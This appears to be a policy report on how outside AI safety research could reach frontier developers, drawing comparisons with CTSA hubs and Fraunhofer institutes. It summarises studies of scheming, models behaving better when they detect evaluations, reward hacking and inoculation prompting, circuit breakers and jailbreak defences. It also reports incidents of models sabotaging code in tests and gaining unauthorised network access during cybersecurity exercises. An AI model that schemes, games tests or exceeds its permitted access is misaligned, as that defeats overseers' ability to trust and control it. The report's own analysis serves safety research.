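# Who could carry AI safety research into frontier developers' practice? Government institutes, the Frontier Model Forum and nonprofits as intermediaries

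## What do CTSA hubs and Fraunhofer institutes do, and what would match them in AI safety?

AI safety is the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by pursuing aims their makers never intended. Universities, nonprofits and government bodies do a good deal of this research, but the most capable models belong to a handful of companies, known as frontier developers, which include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A safety method developed elsewhere doesn't make those models safer until the company that trains them adopts it.

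In medicine, translation means the engineering, realistic testing and handover that bring a published result into routine use. The end point is adoption, which in AI safety means that a developer uses a method in training, testing or running its own models, and that a public record shows this. An intermediary is an organisation that helps results pass from researchers to the firms that could use them.

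For decades, medicine and engineering have had intermediaries that translate research into practice. No organisation was founded to do this for AI safety. Some organisations test developers' models, which is easy to mistake for translation. A tester tells a developer that its model will help with a dangerous request, whereas an intermediary doing translation provides a method that stops the model from helping, in a form the developer can run, with evidence that it works on that model.

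### Two examples of translation

Doctors had prescribed the antibody drug omalizumab for asthma for years before US regulators approved it for food allergies. Companies had looked into the allergy use and then stopped. According to *Congressional Justification FY 2027* (2026), a budget request from the US National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences (NCATS), researchers in one of the centre's programmes continued the work with the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which led directly to the approval. The American Academy of Allergy, Asthma and Immunology then issued guidance on using the drug. The gain came from finishing research that companies had dropped, getting an existing drug approved for a new use and telling clinicians how to use it.

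The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, Germany's big applied research organisation, runs a pilot plant in Münster where companies and research institutions can test and adjust battery production processes. Manufacturers need such tests because they can infer rather little from a recipe's success in the laboratory about whether a production line can make the same cell thousands of times a day. In December 2025 the plant made its first working lithium-ion cell, using only European manufacturing technology from the electrode to the charged cell, according to Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's annual report for 2025, *Innovations for People and Markets*. A larger hall for research at factory scale is still under construction. The German federal government is contributing up to €500 million and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia about €320 million, which gives some idea of what a realistic test bed can cost.

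### Inside a CTSA hub

The programme behind the omalizumab work is the Clinical and Translational Science Awards (CTSA), which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched in 2006. It funds hubs at more than 60 medical institutions, mostly universities and their hospitals. Congress gave it about $630 million for fiscal year 2026, or roughly $10 million per institution if divided equally. That funding isn't entirely secure. For 2026, the administration had proposed folding NCATS, the NIH centre that runs CTSA, into another NIH institute, according to NCATS's *Budget* page. For 2027, it has requested $583.5 million for the programme, a 7.3 percent cut.

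A hub mostly supports other people's research. It provides investigators at the host institution and its partners with services that a single laboratory would struggle to staff. *Exploratory study of the underutilization of CTSA module services* lists statistical plans, help with finding trial participants, and support with submissions to ethics boards and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). As its title suggests, many investigators who could use several services use fewer, so hubs can't count on demand.

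Hubs also train people and give small grants to get projects started. The goals in NCATS's *Clinical and Translational Science Awards (CTSA) Program* include courses for every discipline on a clinical research team and career support for scientists who want to specialise in translation. In *4300 Evaluation and structure of the pilot funding program*, Morozumi, Patel and colleagues (2020) counted 925 pilot grants at the University of North Carolina between 2009 and 2019, each worth between $2,000 and $100,000. Such grants can pay for the preliminary data that a larger funder wants to see.

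The programme also helps hospitals run trials together. Each hospital's ethics board may want to review a joint trial, and the programme's SMART IRB platform helps the sites rely on a single review. NCATS reports that the platform cut approval times from between six and nine months to under three months for 90 percent of studies, and that it has sped up more than 7,000 collaborations since 2018. This is the clearest effect on record for the programme, though the figures come from its funder and measure approval times, not patients' health.

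It is much less clear whether the hubs change what researchers do. In *The rocky road to translational science* (2023), Hak, Lee and Woo searched the publications of 115 research universities for basic science with translational features. Receiving a CTSA did not obviously cause a university to produce more of it. Individual researchers with direct CTSA support did produce more than others, but they had already done so before the award, and their behaviour did not change significantly afterwards.

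The study is limited because it measures publications. A hub that halved the time to start a trial without changing anyone's research interests would look like a failure. But the hubs have not done much to fill this gap. In *Assessing impact on health, health care, and public support*, Welch, Daudelin and colleagues (2025) at the Tufts University hub note that publications, follow-on grants and new research methods have often served as evidence of a hub's impact, and they describe their own attempt to measure effects on health instead.

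### Inside a Fraunhofer institute

Fraunhofer works for firms. At the end of 2025 it had 75 institutes and 30,898 employees, of whom 12,858 were research staff. That is around 400 people per institute, including students and administrators. Its business volume in 2025 was €3.57 billion. Each institute specialises in a technology or a sector. According to an OECD case study, each also finds its own customers and manages its own budget. For example, Fraunhofer IOF, the optics institute in Jena, earned €16.3 million from industry in 2025, according to its *Jahresbericht / Annual Report 2025*.

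Fraunhofer institutes are tied to universities through scientists who hold joint posts. Constantin Häfner, who sits on Fraunhofer's executive board, is a professor at RWTH Aachen University and used to direct the Fraunhofer laser institute in the same city. Joint posts keep an institute close to new results and to the students who will later join it or its clients.

The funding mix is probably the most distinctive part of the Fraunhofer model. Base funding, which the federal and state governments provide in a ratio of 90 to 10, may cover at most a third of contract research, and the institutes have to win the rest. In 2025, industry paid for 31.0 percent of the contract research budget, federal and state projects for 30.1 percent, the EU for 5.0 percent and other sources for 5.0 percent, which left about 29 percent for base funding. Base funding lets an institute work on things no customer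 has asked for yet. Because the institutes also depend on industry revenue, they have to find out what customers want. That dependence also gives them a reason to keep clients happy, which creates a conflict of interest if the same body has to judge those clients.

*Do Companies Benefit from Public Research Organizations?* (Comin, Licht and colleagues, 2019) matched Fraunhofer's confidential contract records to a panel survey of German firms. It found that a 1 percent increase in the size of a firm's Fraunhofer contracts raised its sales growth by 1.3 percentage points and its productivity growth by 0.8 points in the short run. Over 15 years, the effects accumulated to 18 percent in sales and 12 percent in productivity.

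As with the hubs, the firms that hire Fraunhofer may have been stronger to begin with. In a VoxEU column, the economists say they tried to remove this selection bias with a statistical technique that builds instruments from the data itself, using the uneven spread of the errors. Economists tend to use this technique when no outside event, such as a lottery for contracts, pushes some firms towards Fraunhofer and not others. Its assumptions are hard to check.

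The column's two estimates of the effect's size are also hard to reconcile. Taken literally, the first implies that a firm that raised a €100,000 contract by €1,000 would see its sales growth rise by more than a percentage point. The second is about €13 of extra turnover per euro of contract, so for a firm with €20 million in sales, the same €1,000 would add less than a tenth of one percent. The earlier version, Comin, Licht and colleagues (2018), discloses that one of the four economists, Torben Schubert, also had a post at a Fraunhofer institute. A positive effect seems likely, but its size is very uncertain.

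Two of the more detailed results matter more for AI safety than the headline result. Firms gained more the more often they worked with Fraunhofer, which suggests that an ongoing relationship is worth more than a single delivery. Contracts to create new technology also had a stronger effect than contracts to implement existing technology, which is a mild warning because an intermediary for safety research would do a lot of implementation.

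### Five functions, restated for AI safety

CTSA hubs and Fraunhofer institutes work in different fields but perform much the same five functions. They learn what users need, engineer a result into a usable form, validate it under realistic conditions, hand it over, and keep their clients' secrets. An invented case illustrates what each function would involve in AI safety. Suppose a university group has built a probe, a small program that reads the numbers inside a language model as it works and flags answers that the model appears to represent as false. The group developed it on an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, study and retrain, and its paper reports good accuracy.

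An intermediary has to find out whether a developer wants the probe, and in what form. A Fraunhofer institute learns this kind of thing from the firms that pay it, and a CTSA hub learns it from the investigators who come to it. The university group has probably tuned its probe for accuracy on a test set. A developer serving millions of conversations a day may care far more about false alarms, since a probe that wrongly flags one answer in a hundred would produce more flags than its reviewers could check. The developer may already have something better in-house, or it may have no interest in false statements but urgently need a probe that catches requests for help with weapons. The published literature doesn't reliably cover these needs, so the intermediary has to learn about them from the developer's staff.

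The next step is engineering. Research code tends to run slowly, on one model, and with its author operating it. A developer needs reliable software that fits its own systems for training or serving models and adds almost no delay. For the probe, that could mean rewriting it to run alongside a model spread over many chips, then building tools to store its warnings and route them to a person. Academic careers offer little reward for this work, which is a large part of why other fields pay separate institutions to do it.

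Validation means testing whether a method that worked in research also works on the models and under the conditions where it would be used. It is the counterpart of the clinical trial and the pilot plant. The probe might fail on a larger model that represents falsehood differently, in long conversations, or in Portuguese. It might also fail once people try to beat it, so a serious validation would include red-teaming, which means attacking the system with permission to find its weaknesses. Using the method may also do some harm. If a developer trains a model against the probe's warnings, the model could learn to say false things in a way the probe misses, and only a test that includes training would show this.

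A method that passes still has to be handed over to the people who will use it. The omalizumab result reached doctors through a regulator's approval and a professional academy's guidance. Fraunhofer hands over its work through contracts and licences, which brought in €198 million from industry in 2025, and through spin-off companies, of which it founded 29 that year. Handing over the probe would mean supplying code, documentation, a record of where it fails, and advice on where to set the alarm threshold. The developer would also need a named team to maintain it. Without that team, the probe would probably fall out of use when the next model arrives.

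An intermediary also learns things that its clients want kept secret. Fraunhofer researchers solve particular technical problems for individual firms, and the records of those contracts are confidential. In AI safety, the secrets include how a developer builds its models, what its unreleased models can do, and where there are weaknesses in its safeguards, the measures such as refusal training and filters that stop a deployed model from giving dangerous help. Rivals would like to know the first two. Attackers would like to know about weak safeguards, so a leak could hurt the public as well as the client.

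### What an intermediary would need

From these functions follow four needs, and they make a fair test for any candidate.

An intermediary needs contacts inside developers who will explain their companies' problems and later receive the finished work. It needs engineers who have built software for large models, or who can learn quickly from those who have. It also needs a way to run validation on frontier models. Finally, rival companies would all have to trust it not to share what they tell it with the others.

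A developer could offer access or validation without the other. It could invite outsiders to meetings for a year and never let them run anything on its model, or give them generous use of the model while none of its staff have time to adopt what they find. Testing the probe also takes more than an ordinary customer's use of the model, because the probe reads the model's internals and customers can only send text and get text back. Testing what happens when the model trains against the probe would take still more, perhaps including checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training.

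An intermediary also needs trust, which money can't buy quickly. If it worked with only one developer, it could rely on a contract and a personal relationship, but its methods wouldn't change the other developers' models. It therefore has to work with competitors, and each new client gives the existing ones another reason to worry. Fraunhofer routinely works with competing firms, but it has had since 1949 to earn their trust.

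Meeting one of these needs is a poor substitute for meeting another. If skilled engineers have no frontier model to test on, they will build tools for open-weight models, and developers will reasonably ask whether the results carry over. A trusted body with deep access but no engineers could identify developers' problems but not solve them.

### Where the comparison strains

The most visible difference is the number of clients. Fraunhofer's industrial income comes from much of the economy, and its largest group of manufacturing customers, the makers of computers, electronics and optical products, accounts for 15.1 percent of it. An institute that falls out with one firm can find another. An AI safety intermediary might have five or ten possible clients in the world, and losing one would harm it seriously, so every client has leverage over it. Secrets are also harder to keep in such a small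 field, since readers could easily guess which company an anonymised finding about "a leading developer" describes. But having few clients also helps, because a handful of successful handovers would cover most of the frontier, whereas a new way of making batteries has to spread through a whole industry factory by factory.

Ownership of the test bed is a harder problem. Public money could build Fraunhofer a pilot plant, and the institutions that host CTSA hubs have their own patients. A realistic test of a safety method needs a frontier model in use, its training process and its user traffic, all of which belong to the developer. A government could pay to train a large model for research, but that model would have different training data and no users, and developers want to know whether a method works on their own models. So the developer that might adopt a method also decides whether anyone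 can find out if it works.

Developers also have large safety teams of their own. A mid-sized machine builder may hire Fraunhofer because it has no laser physicists of its own, but a frontier developer employs many people who could read the paper on the probe and rebuild it in a few weeks if they thought it worth the time. An intermediary would therefore have to offer more than competent engineering. It could bring knowledge of a much wider range of outside research than a busy team can follow, patience for methods that no one inside has championed, or evidence from several companies that no single company could gather alone. The Fraunhofer finding about new technology suggests that clients gain least from help with existing methods, and clients with strong teams presumably gain even less from such help.

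A frontier developer can replace its best model in the six to nine months that an ethics review for a trial at several hospitals used to take, so a careful validation might come out just as the model it concerns goes out of service. A drug stays the same molecule after approval, and a battery line runs for years on the same process, but a safety method has to be validated again on each new model. An intermediary would therefore do better to hand over a test that the developer can rerun than a certificate that the method once worked. The need to revalidate also favours long relationships over one-off projects.

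A final difference is that developers may not profit from the safety methods they adopt. The Comin study measures success in sales and productivity, because a firm that hires Fraunhofer expects to earn the money back. Some safety methods would also earn back their cost, for instance by making a product more reliable. Others slow a model down, use up computing power or delay a release, while much of the benefit goes to people who never bought anything from the company. Industry contracts help Fraunhofer identify useful work, but in AI safety they would identify what is useful to developers, which overlaps with what makes the public safer but is narrower. This is a reason for a larger share of public or charitable money than Fraunhofer gets, though such money would bring back the hubs' problem of offering services without any assurance that anyone wants them.

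No organisation was built specifically to carry AI safety research into developers' practice, so every candidate already does some other job. Government AI safety institutes test frontier models and do research with public money. The main ones here are UK AISI (the UK AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute) and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing frontier models, which began as the US AI Safety Institute and changed its name again in 2026. The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that large AI companies fund to share safety practices and information among themselves. Dedicated nonprofits, such as METR and Apollo Research, are outside both government and the developers, and have worked largely as third-party evaluators of developers' models or safety practices.

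## How does outside safety research reach frontier developers now?

Outside safety research already reaches frontier developers without a dedicated intermediary. A developer's staff can read a paper and rebuild the method. The company can also hire the researchers, bring them in as fellows, pay for their research or run a joint study with them. These routes differ in who does the engineering and in how much the public can learn about the outcome.

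A developer's engineers can read a paper and build a version of its method for their own systems. This is probably the most common route because it needs no contract or permission, but it leaves few traces, and the paper's authors may never hear about it. It suits simple ideas. Papers on complicated methods usually leave out the failed attempts and some of the settings that turned out to matter, so the engineers have to rediscover them.

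When a developer hires a paper's authors, it gains their unwritten knowledge. They also get access to the developer's models and can argue for their method in internal meetings. But their later work may never become public.

Fellowships bring outside researchers into a developer for a limited period, with its staff as mentors. For example, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in test scenarios. Lynch did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, with co-authors from Anthropic, UK AISI and MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers. Through fellowships, some of the developer's employees know a result well before publication.

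Developers can also fund safety research by people who remain outside the company. In 2025 OpenAI launched a $500,000 red-teaming challenge on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, and included topics related to deceptive models. Such funding draws people to questions the developer cares about, but it doesn't oblige the developer to use the answers. A joint study goes further because both sides contribute staff and the outside researchers get to work with models and data they could not otherwise see.

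### Training against scheming

In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI jointly studied whether training could make models scheme less. A scheming model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. Secret aims are hard to observe, so the two organisations counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task (OpenAI, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025).

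The training used deliberative alignment, an OpenAI technique that teaches a model to read and reason about written rules before it acts. OpenAI applied it to versions of o3 and o4-mini, two of its reasoning models at the time. The rules banned covert actions and strategic deception, and required the model to report violations and to refuse openly if it couldn't do a task within the rules. Different researchers had independently built more than 180 test environments, across 26 evaluations, so that the models would face situations unlike those in training.

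Covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent in o4-mini, though some serious failures remained. On another OpenAI test, which uses conversations that resemble real ChatGPT traffic, the training cut deception from 31.4 percent to 14.2 percent. That gain is smaller, though the figures aren't directly comparable because OpenAI measures deception differently there. A product team would probably care most about this second test because it is the closest to ordinary use.

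The larger drop is also hard to interpret, because models sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it. To check this, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions rose when they removed remarks about evaluation and fell when they inserted them. The training had also made the models more aware of tests, so some of the thirtyfold drop may be due to that awareness.

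OpenAI did most of the model training and supplied the infrastructure. Apollo led the evaluations and analysis, built training environments and connected its tools to OpenAI's systems. An outside group therefore produced much of the evidence about whether OpenAI's training technique worked.

OpenAI then put the tests to use. It published updated results for GPT-5 in that model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, and included the tests in a pilot of safety evaluations across companies. There is much less evidence about the training, and it isn't established whether OpenAI used it later. OpenAI described experimental versions of two models, but its announcement didn't say whether the training would go into a product.

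Test awareness has since become a bigger problem. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists a September 2026 assessment of the released model GPT-6 Astra. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 percent of runs, against 36 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but in 41 to 51 percent of samples it mentioned that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo, which had three days for the work, concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. A developer that adopted anti-scheming training today would have trouble using such tests to show that the training had worked.

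### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting has a much clearer adoption record. It addresses the consequences of reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing the task as intended. A model rewarded for cheating on code may also start to behave badly in situations unrelated to code. Inoculation prompting changes the training instructions to allow or even request the cheating. The model can then cheat while following instructions, so training puts less pressure on it to become a model that cheats when nobody asked.

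Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this on small open-weight models. One of their training examples asks for a function that finds a number's smallest prime divisor, and gives one check, that the function returns 2 for 10. The example's solution cheats by returning 2 for every number. A model that trains on many such examples learns to cheat. Wichers and colleagues added a line, the inoculation prompt, to each request, asking for code that passed only the given check, and trained on the same cheating solutions. They left the line out when they tested the model. It wrote more correct solutions and cheated less than a model trained without the line. Even when every training example was a cheat, two of their four inoculation prompts left the model better at coding than it was before this training.

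They got similar results with a model that learned a misleading shortcut for rating restaurant reviews, one that learned to agree with users' wrong answers in maths, and one that learned rudeness from Reddit replies. They also found a simple way to choose a prompt. The more strongly a prompt brought out the bad behaviour before training, the better it tended to inoculate, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases they checked.

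The method can be brittle, though. In the maths experiment, prompting the model to "behave" as if the user's solution were correct worked, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the prompt much less effective. Wichers and colleagues add in their blog post that developers have to know in advance which behaviour they want to prevent, and that the method sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

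Wichers and Ebtekar did this research as Anthropic fellows. Their co-authors included people from MATS, the nonprofit Redwood Research and Anthropic. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues had been studying the same technique and gave their paper the same main title. In one experiment, they trained a model on Spanish text in capital letters and got it to learn the Spanish without the capitals. According to *Inoculation prompting*, the forum post that announced both papers, the groups learned of each other too late to merge their projects, so they coordinated the release and used the name that Tan's group had proposed.

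Anthropic was already using the method by then. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, published that November, says the company had used inoculation prompting on "a significant subset of our coding environments" since training Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Those models came out in May 2025, more than four months before the papers.

Anthropic did not simply read the two October papers and adopt what they recommend, and it is unclear where it got the idea. Earlier research on emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated ones, found that a model could train on insecure code without misbehaving more broadly if the prompts asked for such code for educational purposes. Anthropic may have built on that finding or thought of the method independently. The October papers supplied a shared name, tests in several settings and a rule for choosing prompts,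 and Anthropic cites both.

Anthropic did the engineering for Claude itself. Wichers and colleagues tested the prompts in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate recorded solutions. Anthropic uses them in reinforcement learning, where a model makes its own attempts and gets rewards for the successful ones, so the fellows' experiments didn't validate the version in use. The system card doesn't isolate the prompts' effect either. Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on 0 percent of a set of coding tasks on which earlier models were prone to cheat, compared with 14 percent for Claude Opus 4.1, but Anthropic presumably used inoculation prompts for both.

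Later experiments by other researchers have had mixed results. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to reward hack with inoculation prompts had misalignment scores very similar to those of models that never learned to hack. The same researchers tried to get this benefit by training a model on synthetic documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted the belief, but this didn't inoculate it. *Steering RL Training* reports that inoculation prompting gave only modest protection and reduced performance, and that results varied a lot between runs.

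Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, found two side effects. Prompts that don't ask for the bad behaviour can still trigger it, and the behaviour the developer wants can weaken. They propose a revised method, which any developer that uses the original has good reason to try.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), working outside the frontier developers, proposed circuit breakers in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* as an alternative to two common defences. Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, but attackers often get round it with unusual wording. Adversarial training adds attacks to the training data, but Zou and colleagues argued that it counters only specific attacks.

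Circuit breakers act on the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Training pushes the states that accompany harmful answers away from their usual values, so that the model can't continue coherently. It keeps the states that accompany harmless answers roughly the same. In principle, the wording of an attack matters much less with this method, because any successful attack has to produce a harmful answer. The group reported that the method withstood attacks that weren't used in training, and that the model lost little of its ability.

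It is unclear whether any frontier developer uses circuit breakers. A company could use a closely related method under another name, so even a careful reading of its system cards might not settle the question.

Some of the inventors' colleagues have helped a frontier developer test a model. Zou and colleagues came from Carnegie Mellon University, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and a company called Gray Swan AI. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI worked with Gray Swan to test whether malicious instructions hidden in outside content could hijack the model. In the Apollo study, too, the outsiders' tests have a clearer record of adoption than the training. This may be because a developer can accept a test without changing how it builds its models.

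OpenAI has meanwhile worked extensively on adversarial training. It built GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models, and trained Astra against it. On OpenAI's tests of hidden instructions, the share of attacks the model withstood rose from 96.23 percent to 99.79 percent. Astra also had high refusal rates on OpenAI's fixed tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Half of those prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, which is some evidence against the objection that adversarial training only stops attacks used in training. A developer with such results needs circuit breakers less than it would have in 2024, even if they work as well as the paper reported.

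### Why results stall

The three cases point to some likely reasons why outside results stall. They can't show how often this happens, and the results that developers never adopted are the hardest to find.

One obstacle to adoption is that a safety method takes engineers' time. It may also make the model slightly worse at something customers pay for, as *Steering RL Training* found with inoculation prompting. Showing that a method works may take repeated experiments, too. Wichers and colleagues generally averaged their results over at least five training runs, because single runs vary. A developer is unlikely to train a frontier model five times to find out whether a prompt helps, so it has to rely on smaller or shorter runs. These demands don't always prevent adoption, however. OpenAI monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools for outside customers, and acknowledges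 that this takes significant computing power.

Another reason is that the research fits products poorly. Researchers tend to use clean data that isolates one behaviour, whereas a developer's training mixes honest work with cheating. The two inoculation groups got conflicting results on this point. In one of Tan's experiments, where half the examples showed the bad behaviour, a general prompt worked much less well than one that described the data accurately. Wichers used a single prompt on every example in an even mix of cheating and correct code, and it worked well. The researchers compared these results in the comments under *Inoculation prompting* and agreed only that the question deserved follow-up experiments. A developer would need the answer before deciding where to put the prompts, and an intermediary could have taken on those experiments.

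A method also needs someone inside the company responsible for it, as the probe in the invented example did, partly to get it time on the training system. Two Anthropic employees co-wrote the Wichers paper, and OpenAI staff trained the models in the scheming study. The circuit breakers paper lists no affiliations with frontier developers. We would expect this pattern if having someone inside matters, but three cases are very weak evidence.

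Companies can fail to act on warnings even from tools they built themselves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company's monitors had flagged flawed training environments and that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms. The environments then stayed in training longer than they should have. An outside group should expect the same problem if it hands over a detector and no one is there to act on its warnings.

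Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether a method has stalled or a developer is using it quietly. Anthropic made its statement about inoculation prompting six months after releasing the first models trained that way. Industry documents can also be vague. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in a report that "some developers and third-party researchers" have begun exploring structured ways to document their assessments of safeguards, but readers can't tell from this which developers are involved or whether any has gone beyond exploring. Researchers who don't know that a company uses their method can't ask how it performed, and funders can't easily reward useful work.

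### Do in-house teams make an intermediary unnecessary?

Developers' own teams also put research into practice, sometimes very quickly. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) appeared on 15 July, and seven weeks later OpenAI released Astra, which it had trained against GPT‑Red. Researchers at Anthropic noticed that nearly all the training meant to make Claude 4 refuse harmful requests had consisted of chats without tools. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that when they added tools to this training, the model misbehaved much less when acting as an agent. These researchers could work on the company's real training environments without negotiating for access.

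In-house teams can also do things that no outsider could order. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and fixed those before putting them back. It later trained a large model on 80 environments it knew were hackable, to see what would have happened without such checks. In simulations, that model attacked outside computer systems, which Anthropic's production models did not do to the same degree. An intermediary would struggle to run this experiment, which requires both a frontier model and the company's real training tasks.

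But even a capable team can miss problems, as Anthropic's did. Before the freeze, the company had been producing environments faster than it could vet them. In 2026 it also found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In its assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that looked partly simulated and partly real and could not be solved within the permitted scope. It then signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff.

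This supports outside scrutiny more than it supports an intermediary, because METR's task is to find out what happened, not to supply a method that prevents it. The argument for an intermediary depends more on what in-house teams have little reason to do. Anthropic's team works on Claude, and its improvements reach other companies' models only if Anthropic publishes them and someone elsewhere rebuilds them. If a team tries an outside method and drops it, the company needn't tell anyone, so its rivals may repeat the failure. When two research groups disagree, as they did over mixed training data, a busy team may pick whatever works on its own model without settling the disagreement.

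An intermediary that worked on methods like GPT-Red would mostly duplicate work that developers already do well. Before starting a project, it should ask whether a developer would probably adopt the method within a few months anyway.

### Should safety researchers serve other organisations too?

Another objection is that frontier developers shouldn't get so much of the field's attention. Banks, hospitals and software companies connect models to private data and let them take actions, and many failures depend on how these organizations set that up. A developer can't foresee all of these uses. In other industries, operators have their own safety duties. Airlines have safety departments even though other companies build the aircraft, and US bank supervisors have long expected banks to check the models they buy from vendors.

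Anthropic's four incidents partly support this view. The same outside partner built all four exercises. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify isolation before each evaluation, tell the model what is out of bounds, and monitor runs as they happen. Safety expertise is valuable at organisations that don't train frontier models.

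The partner could have closed the connection, but the rest of the problem was in the model, which only Anthropic could retrain. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 tended to explain away evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers reran the episode with edits that made a simulation less plausible, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

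Only whoever trains a model can apply a training method, and for a closed model that is the developer. Anti-scheming training, inoculation prompting and circuit breakers all change how a model is trained, so a bank that rents a closed model can't use them. If the developer adopts one, that can change the model all its customers use. The bank can still use monitors, filters and limits on what an agent may do, and researchers who work on those may well do more good at a bank than at a developer.

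## What must be tested on frontier models, and how much access does that take?

Outside researchers don't need a developer's permission to study models they train themselves or download. They can retrain these models, inspect their internals and attack them for as long as they like. Access to a frontier model is hard to get and usually brief, so an intermediary should first find out how much it can learn from other models.

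### Filtering training data

If a model never learns how to make a biological weapon, nobody can trick it into explaining how. Developers have mostly let models learn such things and then taught them to refuse, but anyone with the model's parameters can undo the refusals with a little further training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed the dangerous material from the training data. The team came mostly from UK AISI and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that builds open models. For safety, they used fairly harmless biology related to weapons as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

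Their filter had two stages. First, a language model compiled a list of 6,178 telltale terms from about 15,000 papers on the unwanted topics. About 92 percent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the training data. A small classifier then judged which of the rest were actually about the unwanted topics. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had caught.

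They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models were nearly identical apart from the filtering, so the team could attribute differences between them to the filter. Building and running the filter took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

Measuring what a model doesn't know is surprisingly difficult. On the public test of weapons-related biology, a model can get 46 percent of the questions right by always picking the longest answer. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and added a version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others. In that version, the unfiltered model got 36 percent right and the strictly filtered one 24 percent, about what guessing would achieve. On four tests of general knowledge and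 reasoning, the unfiltered model averaged 56.1 percent and the filtered one 55.5 percent.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on relevant papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with the best safeguards added after training. Those safeguards included circuit breakers, which stopped working even when the team trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. An attacker could train past 10,000 steps at little extra cost, but O'Brien and colleagues suspect that good data would be harder to find than computing power. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 assembling the papers and questions the team used.

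Filtering doesn't help when someone gives the model the missing information. A filtered model answered well when the relevant abstract was in its prompt, which could happen if it had a search tool. Adding circuit breakers fixed this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. Filtering also seems to work better for removing facts than for preventing behaviour. Other groups that filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to attack afterwards.

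The study didn't need any frontier developer's agreement, and it is good evidence that filtering can work, but much weaker evidence about a frontier model. Its models had no training as chatbots, handled only text and did worse than other open models of their size. A much larger model might work out the missing facts from the biology left in its training data, or learn them from the few documents the filter misses. Removing 8 percent of the documents could also weaken abilities that the four general tests don't measure, which would worry a developer with customers in biology. O'Brien and colleagues leave the effect of scale to future work. Some frontier developers had already mentioned filtering their training data, but none had explained precisely what it removed or how it checked the result, so a company may already know how well filtering works at that scale.

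### How close are open-weight models to the frontier?

Researchers who can't afford to train a large model can download one, and the best are now quite close to the frontier. The most careful estimate, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from July 2026, compares how well the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and earlier closed models carry out cyber attacks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only matched a model from almost seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

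UK AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests, and warns against applying either figure to other abilities. Its earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to estimate the gap for AI in general at four to eight months.

When the frontier is moving fast, a model only a few months behind can still be much less capable. In April 2026, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen. Three months later, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that was about to become open-weight, and found it significantly below the most recent frontier models. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models, according to TechInformed's *Open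 weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

Even an open model with the same scores as a closed one wouldn't fully substitute for it. The probe from the invented example might work on one and fail on the other. How well inoculation prompts work seems to depend on how a developer mixes honest work with cheating in its training data, and a company can release a model's weights without releasing the data or the checkpoints. A closed model also usually runs behind filters and monitors, which affect how much another safeguard would add.

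New behaviours are a further problem because they often appear first in frontier models. A training method might look excellent on an open model that rarely detects when it is being tested, but be impossible to judge on a frontier model that often does.

Open models are probably most useful for ruling out bad ideas. A method that fails on GLM-5.2 is rarely worth a developer's time. Researchers can also use open models to fix slow or faulty code before they ask for access to frontier models, and to run attacks that no company would permit on its own systems.

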